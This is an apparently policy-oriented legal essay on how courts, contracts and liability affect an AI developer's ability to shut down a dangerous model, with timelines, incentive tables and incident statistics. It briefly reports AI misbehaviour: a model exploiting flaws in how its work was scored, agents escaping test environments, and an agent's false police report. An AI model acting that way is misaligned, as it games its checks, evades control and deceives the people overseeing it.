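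An administrative stay would probably be the developer's best chance in an emergency, because the developer could switch the system off as soon as the court suspended the injunction. Some judges would hesitate to allow such a change, since they use these stays to keep things as they are. The developer would have to persuade them that customers could get the system back later, while the harm to the public from a delay might be permanent.

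In California's state courts, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that orders a party to change the existing state of affairs, but not one that forbids a change. If a developer had already shut its system down, an appeal would probably suspend an order to restart it, whereas an order forbidding the shutdown beforehand would stay in force during the appeal. A developer in California therefore has a procedural reason to shut a system down before anyone sues.

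### The fastest appeals

In *Barr v. Lee* (2020), an injunction lasted less than a day. The federal government planned to execute Daniel Lewis Lee at 4 p.m. on July 13. That morning Judge Tanya Chutkan blocked the execution because the drug might cause extreme pain. The appeals court refused to lift her order that night, but the Supreme Court lifted it by five votes to four shortly after 2 a.m. Lawyers then found that a stay from another court was technically still in force, which held up the execution for several more hours, and Lee died just after 8 a.m.

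That is encouraging for a developer who needs a quick ruling. If the Court could move so fast to permit an execution, it could move as fast to permit a reversible shutdown. But the government's lawyers had been fighting over the same execution protocol for months and the justices knew the issues well, while the first dispute over shutting down an AI system would be new to everyone. The federal government also succeeds more often than private companies with emergency requests to the Supreme Court.

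The Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after the first court order. The *New York Times* began publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War on June 13, 1971, and a judge in New York ordered it to stop on June 15. The government also sued the *Washington Post*, which had begun publishing the history too. Two trial courts and two appeals courts had ruled by June 23. The Supreme Court heard the case on June 26 and decided for the newspapers on June 30. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented, thought the Court had been "almost irresponsibly feverish". The evidence in a case about a dangerous AI system would be at least as difficult, and two weeks would still be too long if the danger grew over hours.

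The TikTok case took longer but didn't delay the ban. Congress had passed a law that would ban the app in the United States on January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner sold it. After losing in the D.C. Circuit, TikTok asked the Supreme Court on December 16 to suspend the law. The Court heard the case on January 10 and upheld the law on January 17, 32 days after the request and two days before the deadline. The law took effect on time because no court had suspended it. President Trump then delayed its enforcement by repeatedly telling the Justice Department not to enforce it.

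In both *Barr v. Lee* and the TikTok case, the Court knew its deadline. A developer that asks for a stay should also give the judges a deadline, based on its best estimate of when a shutdown would no longer work.

Most injunctions are not lifted this quickly. Of the nationwide injunctions issued before *Trump v. CASA*, higher courts had vacated 14.7% by June 27, 2026, and another 5.9% were suspended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA*. Most of those cases were not about imminent physical danger, so the figures are a weak guide to a shutdown case, but a developer shouldn't assume that an appeal will free it from an injunction.

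### When the losing plaintiff appeals

A plaintiff can use the same fast procedures. After a trial judge refuses to block the shutdown of an AI system, its supporters or customers can ask an appeals court for an injunction pending appeal, and ask it to pause the shutdown briefly while it considers that request. The owners of the Canadian ostriches won two further delays this way after losing at trial.

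In the United States too, an appeals court has blocked a government action after a trial court dismissed the suit against it. On October 20, 2022, a federal judge in Missouri dismissed a suit by six states against President Biden's plan to cancel student debt, because the states lacked standing. The Eighth Circuit froze the plan the next day and granted an injunction the following month. The plan was still blocked when the Supreme Court struck it down in June 2023. Pleters (2026) criticizes the Eighth Circuit for issuing an injunction that the trial court had not issued, arguing that Congress designed appeals courts to correct trial judges' errors. But the states eventually won, so a quick dismissal doesn't always mean that a suit lacks merit.

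In the Pentagon Papers case, too, the New York judge ruled against the government on June 19, but the courts kept the *Times* from publishing while the government appealed. The restraint lasted 15 days, 11 of them after that ruling.

This risk is much smaller if the developer shuts the system down as soon as the judge refuses an order, because the plaintiff then has to ask the appeals court for a restart. The risk is greater when the developer promises to wait for the appeal, or when the trial judge refuses the injunction but keeps the restraining order in place for a few days so that the plaintiff can appeal. Judges often extend the order in this way as a courtesy to the losing side, so the developer's lawyers should ask the judge not to.

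### A contested shutdown, hour by hour

Suppose a developer finds on a Monday morning that its model is breaking into online accounts, as in the first section's hacking example. The model controls 100 accounts, and the developer can repair the damage as long as it controls no more than 10,000. The developer tells its business customers at 8 a.m. that it will switch the model off at 4 p.m. A customer that depends on the model sues in federal court.

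The judge would most likely refuse to block the shutdown, and it would happen on time. Federal judges rejected 63% of requests for preliminary injunctions in a set of more than 12,000 orders, according to Law Street Media's *Report Reveals High Bar for Preliminary Injunctions*. Few of the defendants in those cases could have pointed to an attack in progress. The table covers the less likely case in which the judge grants a restraining order. The times are invented, but a court could take each step.

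| Time since the announcement | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Customer asks for a restraining order | Customer asks for a restraining order |
| 6 hours | Judge grants it after a short call with both sides | Judge grants it for 14 days without hearing the developer |
| 8 hours | Developer sends the appeals court its logs and an engineer's statement | Developer's lawyers are still collecting evidence |
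| 11 hours | Appeals court grants an administrative stay, and the developer shuts the model down | Model is still running |
| 26 hours | Customer asks for a restart | Developer asks the judge to dissolve the order |
| 3 days | Judge refuses to order a restart | Judge hears the developer and keeps the order |
| 5 days | | Appeals court decides that it can't review a restraining order |
| 14 days | | Judge extends the order for another 14 days |
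| 28 days | | Judge grants a preliminary injunction, and the developer appeals |
| 35 days | | Appeals court suspends the injunction, but a Supreme Court justice freezes that decision at the customer's request |
| 42 days | | Supreme Court turns the customer down, and the developer shuts the model down |

The speed of the attack determines what these delays mean.

| Accounts double every | Accounts after 11 hours | Accounts after 42 days |
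|---|---|---|
| Hour | About 205,000 | Every account it can reach |
| 3 days | About 111 | About 1.6 million |
| 30 days | About 101 | About 264 |

If the number doubles every hour, even the best case is too late, and so is the eight hours' notice, because the attack would pass 10,000 accounts before 3 p.m. with or without a lawsuit. If it doubles every three days, the best case does almost no harm, but the worst case is disastrous because the attack would pass 10,000 accounts on about the twentieth day, during the extension of the restraining order. If it doubles every month, the developer could lose every ruling for six weeks and still repair the damage.

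The worst-case delay could also exceed 42 days. If the appeals court refused to suspend the injunction, the order could stay in force until the case ended, as the one against LinkedIn nearly did.

Much of the difference between the two columns comes from the developer's preparation. In the best case, the developer has its evidence ready two hours after the judge's order, and its lawyers go straight to the appeals court. Before any emergency, a developer could draft most of the court papers, choose the engineer who would testify, and decide not to give eight hours' notice of an urgent shutdown.

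## Would legal risk stop a developer from acting first?

Court papers drafted in advance help only a developer that is willing to shut down its system. In a pre-emptive shutdown, the developer acts on signs of danger, before any serious harm or official order. Fear of being sued could delay such a shutdown even if nobody ever went to court.

### Why a developer might hesitate

A developer that shuts down its system pre-emptively loses business immediately. Subscribers want refunds, business customers try a competitor's model, and the customers, investors and lenders described earlier may sue. Even if the shutdown prevents harm, the developer will struggle to prove that the harm would have occurred. A developer that waits may lose nothing, because the warning may turn out to be a false alarm.

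Customers already sue AI developers for giving them less than they paid for. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge in California let part of a proposed class action go ahead. The plaintiffs say Anthropic misled them about how much they could use Claude on its top plans. Customers would lose more from a shutdown than from a usage limit.

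Some customers have sued AI companies for being cautious. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in federal court, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that the slowdown breaks antitrust law and makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, also says AI is dangerous and "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control safety.

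That suit is about an agreement between competitors. A company that switches off its own model has made no such agreement, and antitrust law generally leaves it free to stop selling a product. But if one flaw affected several companies' models, their lawyers might object to a call in which the companies agreed to shut them down. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't need to wait for one. In an emergency, a developer can shut down its own system first and warn the others afterward.

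A developer might also worry that a shutdown would look like an admission of fault. In September 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Its share price fell by more than a quarter that day. Tens of thousands of patients sued, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of their claims. But those claims were about the period when Vioxx was on sale, so withdrawing it earlier would have meant fewer of them.

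American evidence law also reduces this risk. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, victims generally can't use the change to prove that the company was negligent. The rule exists partly so that companies won't avoid repairs for fear of how they would look in court. California makes an exception for some claims about defective products. The rule also doesn't cover what the company knew beforehand, so evidence that managers ignored an engineer's warning could be much more damaging than the shutdown.

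### Why claims over a shutdown are usually weak

Leading developers' standard contracts already let them suspend customers' access. OpenAI's 2025 business terms let the company do so to prevent a credible risk of harm to itself, its services or anyone else. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let it suspend access if it reasonably believed there was a risk to its services or an attack on them. Under those terms, Anthropic would not be liable for the customer's resulting losses.

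OpenAI's clause suits a dangerous model better. A model that is breaking into strangers' accounts may pose no risk to Anthropic's services, so a customer's lawyer could argue that Anthropic's clause doesn't apply. Anthropic could reply that an out-of-control model threatens its services too, but its case would be stronger if the clause mentioned harm to other people.

Both contracts also limited most claims to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A startup that paid $200,000 for a model in that period and lost $5 million when it went offline could recover at most about $200,000, and perhaps nothing. California courts do not enforce such limits against fraud or intentional injury, so the startup would try to show that the danger was a pretext. OpenAI's consumer terms promised subscribers advance notice if the company permanently discontinued its services, which gives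 it a reason to call an emergency shutdown a suspension.

Both companies revise these terms often. A bank or hospital chain may have negotiated its own contract that guarantees uptime, sets a much higher limit on damages and has no broad suspension clause. Before an emergency, the developer's lawyers should know which customers have such contracts.

Investors would rarely win a claim over a premature shutdown, because courts defer to directors' informed decisions. Directors who ignore a danger get less protection. In 2021, a judge in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee the safety of the 737 MAX. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. A board would face more legal risk from its shareholders for leaving a dangerous model running after reading its engineers' warnings than for switching off a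 harmless model for a week.

### When legal risk changes the decision

Let *p* be the chance that a system will cause a disaster if it keeps running, *H* the harm the disaster would do, and *s* the share of that harm the developer would have to pay for. Let *R* be the revenue it would lose by stopping and *C* what it would expect to pay in claims over the shutdown. A developer that cares only about money stops when

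*psH* > *R* + *C*

If nobody could sue over the shutdown, the developer would shut the system down when *psH* was greater than *R*. Legal claims therefore change the decision only when *psH* is between *R* and *R* + *C*. The table assumes a disaster that does $10 billion of harm, and all the figures are invented.

| Chance of disaster | Share developer pays | Lost revenue | Expected claims | Expected liability avoided by stopping | Decision without claims | Decision with claims |
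|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $100 million | $20 million | $10 million | Keep running | Keep running |
| 11% | 10% | $100 million | $20 million | $110 million | Stop | Keep running |
| 30% | 10% | $100 million | $20 million | $300 million | Stop | Stop |
| 30% | 1% | $100 million | $20 million | $30 million | Keep running | Keep running |
| 5% | 10% | $10 million | $100 million | $50 million | Stop | Keep running |

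Suppose a developer would lose $100 million in revenue and face $20 million in claims if it shut the system down, and would bear 10% of the harm if a disaster happened. The claims would change its decision only if the chance of disaster were between 10% and 12%, and nobody could estimate it that precisely in an emergency. Lost revenue has five times as much influence on the decision as the claims do.

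Legal risk matters far more in the last row, where the developer would lose little revenue but owe its customers a lot. There the claims change the decision whenever the chance of disaster is between 1% and 11%. This row might describe a specialized model sold to a few hospitals under generous contracts, or an old model that brings in little money but that the developer has promised to keep available.

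The fourth row is the most worrying. The expected harm to the public is $3 billion, and the developer could prevent it by shutting the system down at a cost of $120 million. It keeps the system running because it expects to pay for only 1% of the harm, or $30 million. Abolishing every claim over the shutdown would not change this decision, because the lost revenue alone is more than $30 million. Raising the developer's share of the harm above 4% would change it, because the developer would then expect to pay more than $120 million.

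A developer's share could easily be that small in a very large disaster. A company worth $50 billion can pay for at most 5% of a trillion-dollar disaster before it goes bankrupt. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Insurance might not solve it. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Victims might also be unable to prove which company's system hurt them.

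Claims over a shutdown make the developer consider what its customers will lose, a useful effect that the formula leaves out. If customers could never sue, a developer worried about its own liability might shut the system down too readily, even if a needless shutdown would cost customers $500 million.

Managers also care about more than money. Most would badly want to avoid killing anyone, which makes them more likely to stop than the formula implies. But they may be too optimistic about a system they built, and so underestimate *p*.

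### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez offers some evidence of how often companies stop harmful systems themselves. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the remaining 1,213 incidents, he recorded what stopped the system or, if nothing did, whether anyone could have stopped it.

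| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private organization decided to stop | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop worked | 32 |
| Nobody used a stop that was available | 340 |
| The technology to stop existed, but nobody had the necessary authority | 506 |
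| Nobody had the technology to stop | 126 |

Private decisions account for almost a third of the 241 stops, more than any other cause, so fear of lawsuits doesn't prevent every company from acting. But many of the companies that stopped a system did so after it had begun to do harm, when stopping was easier to justify.

The 340 unused stops are weak evidence that fear of legal risk deterred developers, because Perez's categories do not record why nobody acted. Some companies may have worried about lawsuits, while others may have wanted the revenue, disputed the harm or not known about it. Some stops may also have been available to a regulator or a customer rather than the developer.

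In many of the 506 cases without the necessary authority, the problem was that nobody could make the company or platform involved act. The figure is therefore not a count of cases in which the law prevented developers from switching systems off.

The line between these two groups is also hard to draw. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident separately. Their answers matched about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only 60% of the time on whether someone could have stopped it. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. A typical hard case was an operator that could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to. The models drew this line differently in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. If no other rule settled a case, Perez counted the stop as available,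 so the true number of unused stops could be well below 340.

The models could agree and still be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, choosing mostly difficult or serious ones, and changed the models' answer on five.

The database also misses most of the shutdowns that matter here, because there may be nothing to report if a developer quietly stops a system before it hurts anyone. The study has no category for court orders that forbid a shutdown, so it can't show how often courts issue them. All 41 court orders it counts stopped a system, such as a facial-recognition program in the São Paulo metro.

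### Systems that developers stopped or held back

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its first racist and antisemitic messages. But Tay was a free experiment that no business depended on, and the problem was obvious. Uber suspended its tests of self-driving cars in 2018 only after one had killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

In more recent cases, a developer came closer to acting on early signs of danger. Perez recounts that Anthropic undid part of a model's training in February 2026 because the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. In April the company froze some of its training environments. It disclosed neither step until August, which shows how easily a voluntary stop can be missing from the public record.

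OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest danger category for cyberattacks. The pause covered only activities that did not meet stricter security rules, and development continued. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in alignment tests. The company gave up the sales from that release, but it did not have to stop a running system, and no customer could claim that its business had come to depend on the model.

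Developers seem willing to stop when few paying customers are affected, but none of these examples shows what a developer would do about a popular product that had not yet hurt anyone. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 doesn't either, because the government ordered it.

The closest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back in August 2025 after users protested. OpenAI had removed it as a product decision, not in an emergency, so the company had little reason to resist. Customer complaints and the threat of cancelled subscriptions were enough to reverse the decision without a court's involvement, and they could put the same pressure on a developer that had switched a model off for safety.

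Keeping GPT-4o available carried legal risk too. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with the model. Seven more suits about harm from ChatGPT followed in November. These suits mostly concerned events before OpenAI brought the model back, but they illustrate how much more a bereaved family can claim than a disappointed subscriber.

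### Lawsuits over failing to stop

Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 put pressure on developers to be more careful. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. If the state proves this, OpenAI could be liable partly for not acting on early warnings.

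California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger a community. It is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

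That sum is trivial if the whole attack counts as one violation, but judges can count each misleading statement separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

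The suit could also discourage other developers from looking for problems or recording them, because the complaint uses OpenAI's own admission to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Courts could reduce the incentive to overlook problems by treating a company that found a danger and stopped promptly much more leniently than one that avoided looking.

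Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court for a far broader order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits argue that the companies can't reliably control their systems. In their complaint, they cite incidents such as an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and quote company executives' predictions of catastrophe.

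The nonprofits say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat (Dino, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*). Federal courts have become skeptical of that kind of injury. The argument has a better chance in California's state courts, because the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization could sue under the Unfair Competition Law after spending staff time to counter a practice that threatened its existing mission.

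Even so, a judge would probably be very reluctant to freeze a whole industry based on predictions. The order would also apply only to new models, so it would not require anyone to switch off a dangerous one already in use. And because the complaint quotes executives' own warnings as evidence against them, some executives might become less candid in public.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the day after the nonprofits sued, before any court had ruled on their claims, and Dino reported no ruling by November 17. California's case had only just begun. Both suits are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would have to pay for failing to shut down a system, but they show that a developer's lawyers can no longer treat leaving it on as the legally safe choice.

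### Making it safer to stop

A legislature could bar customers and investors from claiming damages over a temporary shutdown if the developer honestly and reasonably believed that the system was dangerous. This would make developers less hesitant to act, but the statute would also need to bar injunctions, because otherwise a customer could still ask a judge to keep the system on.

American law has a similar rule for the internet. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that act in good faith to block material they consider objectionable. A business might abuse such a rule. Malwarebytes sold a program that flagged products made by Enigma, a competing software company, as potentially unwanted. Enigma sued, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 would not protect Malwarebytes if it had blocked the products to harm a competitor.

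A developer could likewise cite safety as a pretext for cutting off a rival or escaping an unprofitable contract. A shield might also encourage a developer to release a system too early, because it could withdraw the system later without paying customers for their losses. To limit these risks, the law could cover only shutdowns that preserve the weights, last for a short time and affect every customer alike. It could also require the developer to give a regulator its reasons within a few days. The developer should still owe refunds, and the law should not protect it from claims by people the system had already hurt.

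The Defense Production Act already gives companies broader protection. A company that obeys an order under the Act is not liable for damages or penalties that result from obeying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the 1960s, McDonnell Douglas delivered passenger jets late to Eastern Air Lines because it had put military work for the Vietnam War first. A jury awarded Eastern about $25 million. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976 and held that the protection could cover a company that had responded to informal government pressure instead of a written order.

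That shield would do little for a developer that shut down a system before receiving an order. It might even delay the shutdown, because a developer that could stop today at its own risk or tomorrow with immunity would have a reason to ask the government for an order and wait. The shield also would not protect a company that obeyed an order under some other law, such as the export controls the government used against Fable.

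The Act could also protect the wrong decision. If the government ordered a developer to keep supplying a model that the developer considered dangerous, the developer would face penalties for refusing, but if it complied, the shield might cover any harm the model then caused.

Contracts are the quickest solution because they do not depend on Congress. In every agreement, a developer could reserve the right to suspend a model without notice if it reasonably suspects a danger to anyone, and require the customer to accept a refund or credit and not seek an injunction. A court might still hear a request for an injunction, but the customer would find it much harder to argue that money was not enough. The developer could also offer an older, safer model as a temporary replacement, which would reduce the customer's losses and reasons for suing.

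If the suspension clause is too broad, the developer can use it to suspend a service merely because it has become unprofitable. If the clause lists specific dangers, managers may feel they have to wait until one of them has clearly occurred, and a new kind of danger may not be on the list. A fixed customer credit for each hour offline is predictable, but a large credit makes it more expensive to stay offline as a precaution. The best compromise is probably a general clause with examples, a modest credit and a duty to explain the suspension afterward.

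A contract with customers doesn't bind strangers, investors or the government. It also doesn't help if an employee who notices the danger at night has to reach a lawyer before acting. A developer can prevent that delay by giving its on-call staff written authority to stop a system without consulting a lawyer first, and by promising not to punish them for reasonable mistakes.
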